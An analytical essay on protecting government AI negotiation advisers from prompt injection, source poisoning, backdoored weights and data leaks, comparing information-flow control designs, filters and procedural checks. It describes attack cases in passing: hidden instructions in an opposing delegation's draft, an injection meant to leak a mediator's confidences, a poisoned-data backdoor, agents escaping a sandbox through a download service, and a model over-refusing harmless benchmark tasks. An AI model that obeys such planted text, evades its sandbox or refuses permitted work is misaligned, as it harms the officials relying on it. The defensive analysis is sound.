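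CodeWall got into Lilli, McKinsey's AI system, through SQL injection. McKinsey's programmers had used parameters for the values in a search but pasted the field names straight into the command, and this part of the system didn't require a login. CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and the standing instructions for how Lilli should answer. An attacker could have rewritten those instructions with a single command. In a foreign ministry, an attacker with the same access could instruct the AI negotiation adviser to add 20 to every estimate of the other side's minimum.

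McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the problem within hours and that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that anyone accessed client data. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact commands, so outsiders can't confirm its full account. But nobody disputes that there was a vulnerability, and McKinsey could fix it quickly because it was an ordinary software flaw.

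CodeWall also warns that changing an instruction leaves no log trail, but that depends on how an organisation sets up its database. A ministry can keep every version of its AI adviser's instructions, record who changed them and require a second person's approval, as software teams already do with code.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that conventional flaws can give attackers a way to reach the AI, and that AI flaws can make a conventional breach worse. A trainee who can edit the shared document store is a risk even without a language model, but if he adds a false document, the AI adviser may repeat its claims to the whole delegation. The ministry still needs to remove the accounts of people who leave, check that a downloaded model is the file its developer released, and keep logs that an intruder can't edit.

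The failures that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines would also be familiar to security engineers. It classifies all eleven of its main case studies as failures to control where information flows. It also discusses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous agents. The agents' test environment blocked direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for downloading software could make requests on their behalf. Reviewers of a diplomatic adviser should look for the same mistake, since a system that can't send data out directly may still be able to do so through another system.

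### Schneier's prediction

At the Weatherhead Center's *Algorithmic Power* panel at Harvard on 28 January 2026, Bruce Schneier said that as soon as an AI system makes recommendations to a government, "that means it will be hacked", according to the Harvard Gazette.

He supported this with two precedents, though neither involves hacking a government's AI adviser. Governments have long hacked each other's power grids and internal databases, which is strong evidence that somebody will try, especially given the repeated break-ins at foreign ministries. Observers also now see states flooding the internet with propaganda to change how AI systems answer. This shows intent, but its effect on the answers is disputed, as discussed earlier.

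Schneier's site also carries a more technical argument based on the same mixing of instructions and data. The *OODA Loop* essay, named after a fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, says prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on the same site, calls the problem unsolvable but later says nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible. The evidence better supports the more cautious claim that the problem might be unsolvable.

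Even if some injection always succeeds, the attacker may not get what he wants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as only the first of several steps in an attack, which gives defenders more than one chance to stop it.

Schneier is probably right that any AI adviser important enough to attract attention will be hacked, if "hacked" means that a hostile party will try to corrupt it and will sometimes get a false statement or an instruction into it. The claim that this will change what governments agree to has much less support. He gave no deadline, so a ministry can't conclude that he was wrong because its adviser has gone five years without a known incident. He doesn't think governments should give up on the technology. He told the panel he expects them to use a government-built AI for sensitive negotiations, and cited Switzerland's Apertus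 as the trailblazer.

### Bribed aides and planted interpreters

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the problem is new to diplomats. Governments have long depended on advisers and interpreters whom the other side could bribe, deceive or plant. An interpreter can soften a threat without either delegation knowing. Ministries could not prove that their aides were incorruptible, so they kept negotiating but limited what each aide knew and asked for second opinions.

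OpenAI similarly compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to fool him, so it limits how much he can pay out. OpenAI recommends placing the AI under the same controls as a person in that job. It also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person does, but OpenAI sells such agents and so has an interest in that conclusion.

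The comparison with a bribed aide is a good guide to limiting damage, but one corrupted model, unlike an aide, can serve many delegations. Mint reports that Singapore has signed agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US State Department's StateChat reportedly runs on an OpenAI model. The two countries' diplomats may not use the same model, but ministries that want the strongest models have few suppliers to choose from. Suppose thirty delegations at a fisheries conference use AI advisers built on one model, and someone has slanted it towards a particular quota formula. A delegation that asks its allies for a second opinion would hear the same recommendation from each of them, and might mistake it for independent agreement.

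A ministry also can't vet a model as it would an aide, by investigating debts, travel and friends, and it can't deter a model from betrayal with the threat of prison. It can question the model at length, but the experiments on secret loyalties showed that this may reveal little.

The ability to copy A's model probably helps the attacker most, because B can rehearse an attack on the copy first. B has no such way to rehearse bribing A's aide, and if he reports the offer, B has exposed itself and may have wrecked the talks.

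People also have what the second Schneier on Security essay calls an interruption reflex. When something feels wrong, they tend to stop and ask someone, while a model will usually just answer. The reflex is far from reliable. The same essay describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, pretended to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

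In some ways a human adviser is a greater risk than an AI system. He can want money or revenge, and he can decide which secrets are worth stealing. He remembers what he learned after he changes jobs, whereas a ministry that runs its own AI system can delete the system's notes and cut off its access to the files. An aide who has spied for the other side for twenty years may also know how the ministry looks for spies.

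The ministry can use copying too. If it suspects that B's covering letter has influenced the adviser, it can start a fresh session without the letter, ask the same question several times, and compare the recommendations. This check wouldn't work with a human aide who had read the letter, because he would still remember it.

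## Which technical safeguards protect the adviser's integrity?

Starting a fresh session without B's covering letter helps only once somebody suspects the letter. A ministry also needs safeguards that work when nobody suspects anything. A few of these guarantee that a certain kind of attack will fail, however the attacker words it, but most only make attacks less likely to succeed. The guarantees mainly cover which files the adviser opens and where it sends text, and do much less to keep its advice accurate.

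### Keeping the draft away from the planner

Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and uses ordinary code to restrict what the data can influence and where it can go. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES apply this to language models. Their designers assume that a model may always be vulnerable to prompt injection, so they try to prevent harm even when it follows injected instructions.

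Both designs build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but doesn't read untrusted documents. A quarantined model reads those documents but has no tools, so it can't search, open files or send anything.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a short computer program. Ordinary software then runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, which extends the design. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against the owner's rules and allows or blocks the call.

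*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the planning model. It stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information about the text, it queries a quarantined model and can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

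Labels combine cautiously. Anything made from trusted and untrusted material counts as untrusted. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read document *x*, then only people allowed to read both *x* and *y* may read something made from the two:

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

### One draft, step by step

Suppose the fisheries negotiator uploads the other delegation's draft and asks which articles conflict with her minister's instructions. A system that combined these ideas could handle the request as follows:

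1. The privileged model reads her question but not the draft. It plans to extract the articles, open the minister's instructions, compare the two and show her the result.
2. Ordinary code opens the draft and labels it untrusted, because the other delegation wrote it. It labels the minister's instructions trusted and secret.
3. A quarantined model reads each article and fills in a form with fixed fields: the article's number, its subject (chosen from a list), any notice period in days, and the exact words that matter.
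4. Code rejects a form with the wrong kind of entry, such as a sentence where the number of days should be.
5. A quarantined model compares the forms with the instructions. Code labels the result both untrusted and secret, because it draws on both documents.
6. Code lets the result appear on the negotiator's screen, but would block any attempt to email it to somebody who may not read the instructions.

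If Annex II contains a hidden sentence instructing AI systems to search the delegation's files for its fallback position, the quarantined model may attempt to follow it. But that model has no search tool, and the privileged model never receives the sentence. The draft therefore can't trigger a search of the files, even if whoever wrote it knows exactly how the system works.

The draft can still affect which planned steps the system takes. If the plan is to open a legal memo whenever an article mentions suspension, the other delegation can decide whether that happens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). It lets an attacker choose among steps already in the plan, but not add new ones.

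### A false summary still passes

None of these six steps checks whether the forms are filled in correctly. Hidden text could lead the quarantined model to enter 300 days' notice instead of 30, or to file the suspension clause under "other", and the code would accept either because both are valid entries. Limiting an attacker to changing stored values is a severe restriction when the target is an agent that pays bills, but an attacker targeting an adviser may want only to put one wrong value in a briefing.

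Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could block any summary that depends on untrusted text, but then the negotiator couldn't get a summary of the other side's draft.

The FIDES evaluation has different priorities from a delegation's. FIDES checks its rules before tool calls and treats answers to the user as inconsequential. Costa and colleagues count no successful attacks when the rules are on, but they exclude several kinds of case, including attacks that change the text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. A delegation would worry about exactly those attacks.

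A ministry could add more ordinary code to check that every quotation appears in the draft and that every article has a form. These checks would catch an invented quotation or a missing article, but not a misleading explanation of a genuine quotation. The screen could also mark which statements rest on the other side's text, so that the negotiator knows what to check.

### What the guarantee costs

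Most measurements of how much safeguards reduce task performance use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks such as answering emails, booking hotels and paying bills. Researchers can run the tasks with or without planted attacks.

An early summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks while keeping task performance "comparable". Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with two recent models, and *SPA* (2026) tested a separate design that also fixes its plan in advance. The FIDES figures below are averages calculated from its results in the benchmark's four environments, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

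| Design and model | Harmless tasks completed without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 5 (Sharma and colleagues) | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 (Sharma and colleagues) | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o, compared with a basic agent (Costa and colleagues) | about 82% | about 52% |
| Advance planning with labels (*SPA*) | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The studies used different models and rules, so the table can't show which design is best. A basic agent that followed the FIDES rules but couldn't hide text completed only about 41% of the tasks, so hiding text recovered some of the loss. In the *SPA* test, enforcement lowered the attack success rate only from 0.4% to 0.0%, which looks like a small gain for what enforcement gives up. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so it can't show how much the rules would protect against a better attacker.

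It is unclear whether stronger models lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a different benchmark, where CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. In the table, however, the smaller Claude model, Haiku, completed 71 tasks with CaMeL and Sonnet completed 63, though a gap of eight tasks could easily be chance.

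Some of CaMeL's failures are intended. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and change the rent payment to match. In Sharma and colleagues' test, CaMeL refused the correct payment, presumably because the amount came from a file that an attacker could have written. Across all the tasks, it refused 41% of the actions the agent was entitled to take.

An adviser would probably lose less, because most of its tasks end with an answer on the negotiator's screen rather than a payment. It would have more trouble with a request to make whatever changes the covering letter asks for. None of these benchmarks includes treaty analysis, so a ministry would have to measure the loss on its own work.

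The extra computing is affordable by comparison. In *SPIDES* (2026), information-flow control for agents that use a web browser roughly doubled the price of a task, from $0.17–0.66 to $0.37–1.42. Costs can rise much further when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on the same 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Even $76 is a small sum for a foreign ministry, but the extra steps would make the adviser slower.

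### Spreading labels and careless handovers

Cautious labels tend to spread, which security engineers call label creep. The comparison of the draft with the minister's instructions is labelled both untrusted and secret, and so is any strategy paper based on it. After a few months of talks, the code might block nearly everything the delegation wants to do.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread in teams of 5 to 20 agents, without using a language model. Labels spread less when agents could pass information directly to each other instead of through intermediaries. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. But connecting every agent directly to every other creates many links to monitor, from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20.

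Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove them. For example, a lawyer might compare a summary with the draft and mark the summary as trusted. Each removal makes the adviser more useful but gives an attacker another decision to influence.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, in which one read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An attacker's text in the database could therefore make the system send private data to an outsider, even though CaMeL worked as designed in each agent.

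The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the second benchmark, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average. A ministry that adds a drafting agent to a protected research agent should therefore check the handover between them, even if both agents came with a guarantee.

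Protection depends on the owner's rules as well as the system's design. Sharma and colleagues examined which actions CaMeL would have allowed if the model had proposed them. The rules supplied for AgentDojo permitted every action needed for 16 of the 609 attacks, though those attacks would still have had to persuade a model to act.

CaMeL checks each action against its rules while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, which suits rules about the order of actions. A delegation could require that its legal adviser approve every reply before it is sent. The software could then reject a plan that lacked this step before opening any documents.

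### Filters and training

Developers can add filters designed to detect hostile text before the adviser uses it, and they can train the model to ignore instructions in documents. Both measures are easier to add to an existing product than a new architecture and can considerably reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither can guarantee that any given attack will fail.

The strongest evidence for caution comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The result applies beyond prompt injection, because some of the defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful content out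 of a model.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. A spoiler with a web page may not use that much, but an intelligence service might.

Current models resist many attacks, but not all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers could see the full conversation, and had to make the agent do something harmful while hiding it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and depended more on who trained the model and how than on its capability.

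*INFUSE* (2026) tested undefended models against a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted better than most, with a success rate of 8.4% for the attacks, but they still cut the share of tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%. A hostile party could therefore make an adviser less useful even if the adviser seldom follows the attacker's instructions.

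Scores go out of date as attackers learn, so a ministry should ask for recent ones. The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and the major developers. Rounds took place in June, July and August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Filters can also prevent a system from completing harmless tasks. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo and found that one filter cut the completion of harmless tasks from 85% to 40%, a bigger loss than any in the table above.

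AgentVisor uses a second model to check each action that the main model proposes. The checker receives the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the outside documents, so an attacker can't easily send it instructions. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. However, they used handwritten attacks that weren't refined against AgentVisor, so these results are comparable to the near-zero rates in the papers that Nasr and colleagues re-examined. The checker also examines actions, so it may miss a misleading summary that involves no suspicious action.

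Training a model to resist injected instructions can make its judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open-weight Llama model with a version trained this way. In one test, users asked only for summaries of emails, and the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply 54.0% of the time and the trained one 88.2%. In another test, neither model obeyed the injected instructions, but the trained one reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original. Those reports may be a delegation's only sign that somebody is trying to corrupt its adviser.

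### Signatures, fixed versions and isolated computers

Provenance is the record of where something came from and who has changed it. A digital signature protects A against a third state that forges or alters B's letters, but only if the two ministries exchange keys safely before the talks and B keeps its signing key secret, since anyone who steals that key can sign letters as B.

Checking a signature won't reveal a false statement or hidden instruction that B put in the draft before signing. Many newspapers, web pages and reports also have no signature to check. The software should therefore label a validly signed draft "from B", never "trusted".

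The same limit applies to a model's weights. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that in 2025 a lone researcher planted text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek later collected it to train its R1 model. After the release, the researcher could use the resulting backdoor to get past the model's restrictions, even though a signature on DeepSeek's files would still have been valid.

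Mahmood's account relies on other researchers' work, and his brief argues for faster American adoption of AI agents. But the case shows why developers should record where their training data comes from. Such a record wouldn't have exposed the planted text, but a developer who learned of the attack could use it to trace the text and find the other models trained on it. A ministry would probably have to make the record a condition of purchase.

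Version pinning means using one fixed version of a model until the ministry chooses to replace it. If the ministry has its own copy, its software can check each time the adviser starts that the files haven't changed. If it uses a supplier's online service, it can rely only on a contract. Pinning keeps earlier test results relevant but delays security improvements.

Isolated hosting goes further by running the adviser on computers with no internet connection. A hidden instruction then can't make the adviser send anything to an outsider over the internet, and planted web pages can't reach it directly. The ministry loses live news, has fewer models to choose from, and needs staff to run the system. National models would have the same limits if run this way.

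People also have to bring documents into an isolated system, and B's draft would be among the first. If staff imported selected articles once a week, they would have time to check them and a record of what the adviser read. A convincing false article could still get in, so isolation protects the delegation's secrets better than its judgement.

### Asking a second adviser

A ministry can put the same question to two advisers and investigate when their answers differ. Suppose an attacker misleads each of them on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

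0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of questions. But if the same poisoned article causes all the errors, both are wrong on up to 10%, and the second adviser adds no protection.

For cases in between, let *p* be the chance of misleading each adviser and *r* the correlation between their errors. The chance of misleading both is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two advisers are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong on 18% of questions, so staff would often see a disagreement to warn them. If the advisers always fail together, they never disagree, and staff get no such warning.

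Using models from different developers doesn't make their errors independent. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time. At those rates, an attacker who misled one adviser on 10% of questions would mislead both advisers on 4.4–8.1%. This estimate is rough because attacks that worked on the less resistant models rarely worked on the more resistant ones.

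The advisers would be more independent if they read different material. For the port lease, one could use only the ministry's own cables and the other only public sources. If the adviser using public sources estimates B's minimum at 80 and the one using cables estimates 60, somebody should find out why. Comparing the estimates would be a good defence against planted web pages, unless the cables repeat lies told by B's officials.

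The second adviser has to read the draft to check a summary of it. But it can fill in the same forms separately, and ordinary code can compare the answers. If one form gives a notice period of 30 days and the other 300, a person needs to read only that article. Comparing fixed fields also avoids many false alarms, since two honest summaries rarely use the same words.

### Testing with planted documents and repeated cases

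A ministry can test its adviser's vulnerability to source poisoning by planting false documents in a separate copy of the document store. For example, staff could add a few invented trade newsletters with the claim that B will refuse anything under 80, then compare the adviser's estimates of B's minimum with and without them. Staff would have to keep the newsletters out of the live system and its memory so that they don't distort real advice.

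*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of agent security, includes a similar test that replaces a source document. It classes this as source poisoning rather than instruction hijacking. A ministry should make the same distinction, because an adviser that ignores hidden instructions may still rely on false information in the documents it reads.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that an adviser is secure. If false documents mislead an adviser 10% of the time, it still has a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests. It takes 29 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 10%, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 1%. These figures only apply to attacks like the ones tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the same warning about GPT-5.5, which resisted all 949 of their attack cases even without CaMeL.

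Repeated benchmark cases can reveal a change in the adviser's habits. The ministry could write a port lease case, record the prices that the adviser recommends, and run the case again after every update. Suppose the recommended price normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. By the formula used earlier for real negotiations, detecting a shift of 5 from a well-established average would take

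*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5 / 5)² ≈ 7.8,

or eight runs. That could take an afternoon, whereas finding a bias in real negotiations could take decades.

A test case would be more useful if it were also run with different country names. If the adviser recommends 80 when the port belongs to an invented country but 90 when it belongs to country B, something connected with B's name is affecting the advice. The cause could be a backdoor, poisoned sources or a real fact about B that the case left out, so the difference would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

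Models may also behave differently in tests. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without attacks. They suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with hostile use. A ministry should therefore make its test cases look like ordinary work and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

### Matching safeguards to attacks

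To limit what an adviser can do when an attack succeeds, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving a model no more access than the party whose text it is processing. Information-flow control is one way to enforce such a rule in code.

American standards for developers were less settled in May 2026, when Mahmood published his brief. He reports that CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, thinks security concerns are holding back government use of AI agents. He says CAISI could still publish voluntary standards covering training data, staff, infrastructure and model audits. He also suggests that the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lead exercises to find weaknesses in developers' supply chains. A 2026 defence law calls for a security framework, but Mahmood notes that it sets no specific timeline and covers only developers that supply the Pentagon.

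A foreign ministry therefore can't assume that its supplier already meets a suitable official standard. It would do better to identify the attacks it fears and choose safeguards against each. The table below is an assessment based on the evidence above, not an official ranking.

| Attack | Most useful safeguards | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that tries to open or send files | Information-flow control; isolated hosting | Actions that the owner's rules allow |
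| Hidden text that slants a summary | Quotations checked by code; forms filled in by a second model | A genuine quotation with a misleading explanation |
| A forged letter from a third state | Digital signatures | A forgery signed with a stolen key |
| False web pages | Advisers that use different sources; tests with planted documents | A false claim that has reached all the sources |
| A backdoor in the weights | Training-data records; a second model from another developer | A trigger that nobody has tested, or one that affects both models |
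| A silent change of model | Version pinning on the ministry's own computers; repeated cases | Faults already present in the pinned version |
| A staged speech or an extreme opening offer | Repeated cases that include bluffing | A bluff unlike those in the cases |

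## What procedures should surround the adviser, and what if both sides share it?

Every safeguard in that table lets some attacks through, so ministries usually add a rule that a human makes the final decision. This rule offers little protection if the human's understanding of the talks comes from the adviser.

In the port example, State A aims for 90 because its adviser wrongly estimates State B's minimum at 80 instead of 60. A's chief negotiator still makes the decision, but all the options she compared depend on the false figure. Her approval is a check on the adviser only if she knows something about B's minimum that didn't come from the adviser.

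Even without an attacker, people often work poorly with AI. *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, an essay from the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, cites a 2024 review in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when making decisions. The essay also warns that the State Department may treat the officials best able to check an AI's answers as the most expendable.

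### Keeping an independent picture

Before the delegation consults the adviser, each official can privately estimate both sides' reservation values, as a range with reasons, and somebody can date the papers and lock them away. If three officials put B's minimum between 50 and 70 and the adviser then reports 80, the delegation should find out where the 80 came from. The adviser may be right, so the delegation should not overrule it because of the gap alone. Estimates written afterwards are much less useful, because anchoring pulls them towards the adviser's figure. Reading the adviser's briefings for months also anchors officials, so at least one person should follow the talks without using the adviser.

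The delegation should also keep its true limit out of the adviser. Leaving out the number isn't enough, because questions can reveal the limit, as the four prompts about the port did. One method is to ask about the same fixed set of prices every time, say 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and compare the answers with the limit on paper. Any analysis of the fallback, State C's port, needs the same care. These precautions make the advice vaguer. The adviser can't warn the negotiator that she is about to accept terms worse than no deal, so she has to check that herself.

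The team should assign someone to argue against the adviser's main recommendation. She will do it better if she studies the question and the original documents before reading the adviser's argument. Colleagues can easily ignore objections they know are part of her job, so she should have to produce an alternative figure or draft, which the chief negotiator then accepts or rejects in writing.

The last procedure is to trace each key claim to its source. A claim is key if the delegation would change its offer after learning the claim was false, and a long briefing may contain only ten of these. For each one, an official reads the original document instead of another summary, and asks who wrote it and who gains if A believes the claim. Five newsletters that copied one press release count as one source. Tracing works better against invented claims than against staged speeches.

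Nobody seems to have measured how long these procedures take in a real negotiation, so the figures below are rough estimates for a delegation of five preparing one round of talks.

| Procedure | Working time |
|---|---|
| Recording estimates of both reservation values | 5 hours (one hour each) |
| Comparing the adviser's answers with the true limit by hand | 1 hour |
| Arguing against the recommendation | 13 hours (a day for one official, then an hour's meeting for all five) |
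| Tracing ten key claims | 3 to 4 hours (20 minutes each) |

The total is about 22 hours. According to the Technology Modernization Fund, StateChat users report saving an average of two hours a week, so five people would save that much time in just over two weeks.

The real savings may be smaller. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department's survey was opt-in and that the department warned against drawing statistical conclusions from it. Some regular users who saved no time blamed the effort of verifying answers. People can also misjudge their own speed. fp21 describes a trial in which software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, although they took 19% longer.

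If a new draft arrives overnight and the session starts at nine, the delegation won't have 22 hours. In little more than an hour, it could trace just the three most important claims and compare the adviser's figures with the estimates in the safe.

### If a delegation suspects compromise during the talks

Suppose an official discovers halfway through the port talks that the trade newsletters behind the figure of 80 come from a publisher nobody has heard of.

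The delegation should stop using the adviser but not wipe it. Staff should disconnect it and copy its logs, memory, standing instructions, source documents and version number, because a hurried reset would destroy the evidence of what it had read. Short retention periods can also destroy that evidence. According to the State Department, an early prototype of StateChat deleted each conversation after 24 hours, which helps secrecy but would leave very little for an investigator to examine a week later.

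American agencies also have legal recordkeeping duties. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how to decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. Agencies may dispose of those records only under a schedule the Archives has approved.

The delegation then lists every position that relied on the adviser. This is quick if each paper has a line recording what the adviser contributed. Otherwise, it is mostly guesswork. A's list might include a planned offer of 90, a budget request to the finance ministry and a reply on the suspension clause. Whatever A is about to send should come first.

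People who haven't read the adviser's briefings work out those positions again from the original documents. If they estimate B's minimum at about 60, A can drop the planned offer of 90 without anyone outside knowing. An offer A has already made is harder to withdraw, because going back to 80 looks like bad faith. A might instead ask for something in return, such as a longer lease, or rely on the common rule that no single point binds either side until they settle the whole treaty.

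New analysis won't help much if the problem is a leak. A should then assume B knows A's limit, but A can still change it. If State C agrees to offer its port for less, A no longer needs to pay 100, and B's information is out of date.

All this could take days, and an unexplained request for a recess would suggest to B that something is wrong. A delegation can avoid that by putting review days in the timetable before the talks begin.

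Deciding whom to tell is harder. An ally whose papers were in the system needs to know quickly, because its position may have leaked, and agreements on sharing classified information usually require a warning. An ally that uses the same model may be getting the same bad advice. But every extra person who knows could leak the news, and first suspicions are often wrong. I would tell the first ally at once and explain what A doesn't yet know. I would tell the second when there is evidence that the fault is in the model and not in A's documents. Telling B might even make sense if a third state has been forging B's letters.

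### False alarms

A spoiler can exploit these procedures by falsely telling a journalist that he has hacked the adviser. If A suspends the talks for three days after every such claim, the spoiler can halt them whenever he likes, but A can't safely ignore every claim either.

The response should therefore depend on how specific the claim is. For a bare boast, staff should spend an afternoon checking the model's files, rerunning the port test case and comparing the adviser's estimates with the ones in the safe. If the claim quotes an unpublished document, they should follow the full procedure. If A's offers still make sense on the estimates its officials wrote down beforehand, the minister can also truthfully tell parliament that the offers don't depend on the adviser.

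### What existing rules cover

The State Department's published rules mostly cover what happens before staff use a tool. According to the Technology Modernization Fund, the department has training for staff at all levels and standards for how they can and can't use its AI. Independent specialists tested StateChat for ten categories of risk tailored to diplomacy, and a team from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security supported the adversarial testing. The department's *Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024), written under a White House memo that has since been replaced, also describes requirements for the officials who own each AI use and an annual inventory of those uses. The department doesn't seem to have published a procedure for suspected compromise during talks.

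Britain's Foreign Office has an AI tool for routine consular emails. Slunkin describes how a language model drafts the replies and officers quickly approve or edit them. This is sensible for a lost passport because the officer already knows the right answer, whereas a negotiator reading an estimate of B's minimum doesn't know what the correct figure is.

Communications practitioners writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) suggest keeping high-stakes decisions and sensitive communications "human only". A negotiator who followed this strictly would hardly use an AI adviser for anything important, though one who followed it loosely might still base their own decision on the adviser's briefing.

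Guidance for mediators is more about values than procedures. CMI, a Finnish mediation organisation founded by former president Martti Ahtisaari, launched its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* in March 2026. They commit CMI to treating AI output as one input among many, getting informed consent, protecting data rigorously, and giving up AI where it no longer serves peace. They would discourage a mediator from relying on the figure of 80 alone, but they include no method for checking it. CMI also offers a course on digital risks for mediators, according to Giovanardi (2025).

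The UN's material is scattered. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) appears to be a binding procedure, with an effective date and a contact office, but it covers synthetic sound and video, not advice. UN Peacemaker's *UN guidance for mediation* includes a document in which mediators are asked to consider how digital technology and data affect the balance of power in a conflict.

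The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats* is closer to what a delegation needs. It recommends asking, before using a system, whether adversaries can manipulate it with misleading data or probe it for sensitive information. It also asks who is responsible for decisions the output influences. A ministry would still have to turn those questions into a routine.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but it doesn't mention diplomacy. An adviser that a ministry used only for arms-control talks might qualify, but a general chatbot that also handles fisheries and consular letters probably wouldn't, because national security isn't its only purpose. The same article protects member states' powers over national security, and a government could try to interpret that provision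 broadly.

The exclusion may make little practical difference. The Act's strictest duties, which include protection against data poisoning, apply to uses on its high-risk list, such as hiring, border control and law enforcement, but treaty negotiation isn't on the list. The list does cover AI that helps courts research facts and law, or that people use "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. It is unclear whether this includes tools for mediation between states, because the Act's preamble refers to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. Developers of the most powerful general models have separate security duties under the Act, whoever their customers are.

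### A tool for the mediator

Both sides in a negotiation are likely attackers of a mediator's tool, and both have good reasons to send it documents. Some of these tools analyze the talks themselves. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022), for example, is about using machine learning to make sense of structured negotiations between parties to a conflict.

Such a tool may hold what each side has told the mediator in confidence. If A has admitted that it would go to 100, B could hide an instruction in its next paper telling the tool to include that figure in the mediator's summary. B would need no other way to extract the figure, because the mediator sends the summary to both sides. She can prevent this by preparing joint texts in a session that contains only material both sides have already seen, and keeping each side's confidences in a separate store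 that the session can't access.

A party that dislikes the outcome could also blame the tool. Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) discusses the International Bar Association's guidelines on the subject and whether mediators can use AI without weakening confidentiality, neutrality and the parties' control of the process. B has reason to doubt the neutrality of software supplied by A's government, even if it works perfectly. Asking both sides to approve the tool beforehand makes later complaints less convincing.

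### Flooding a public consultation

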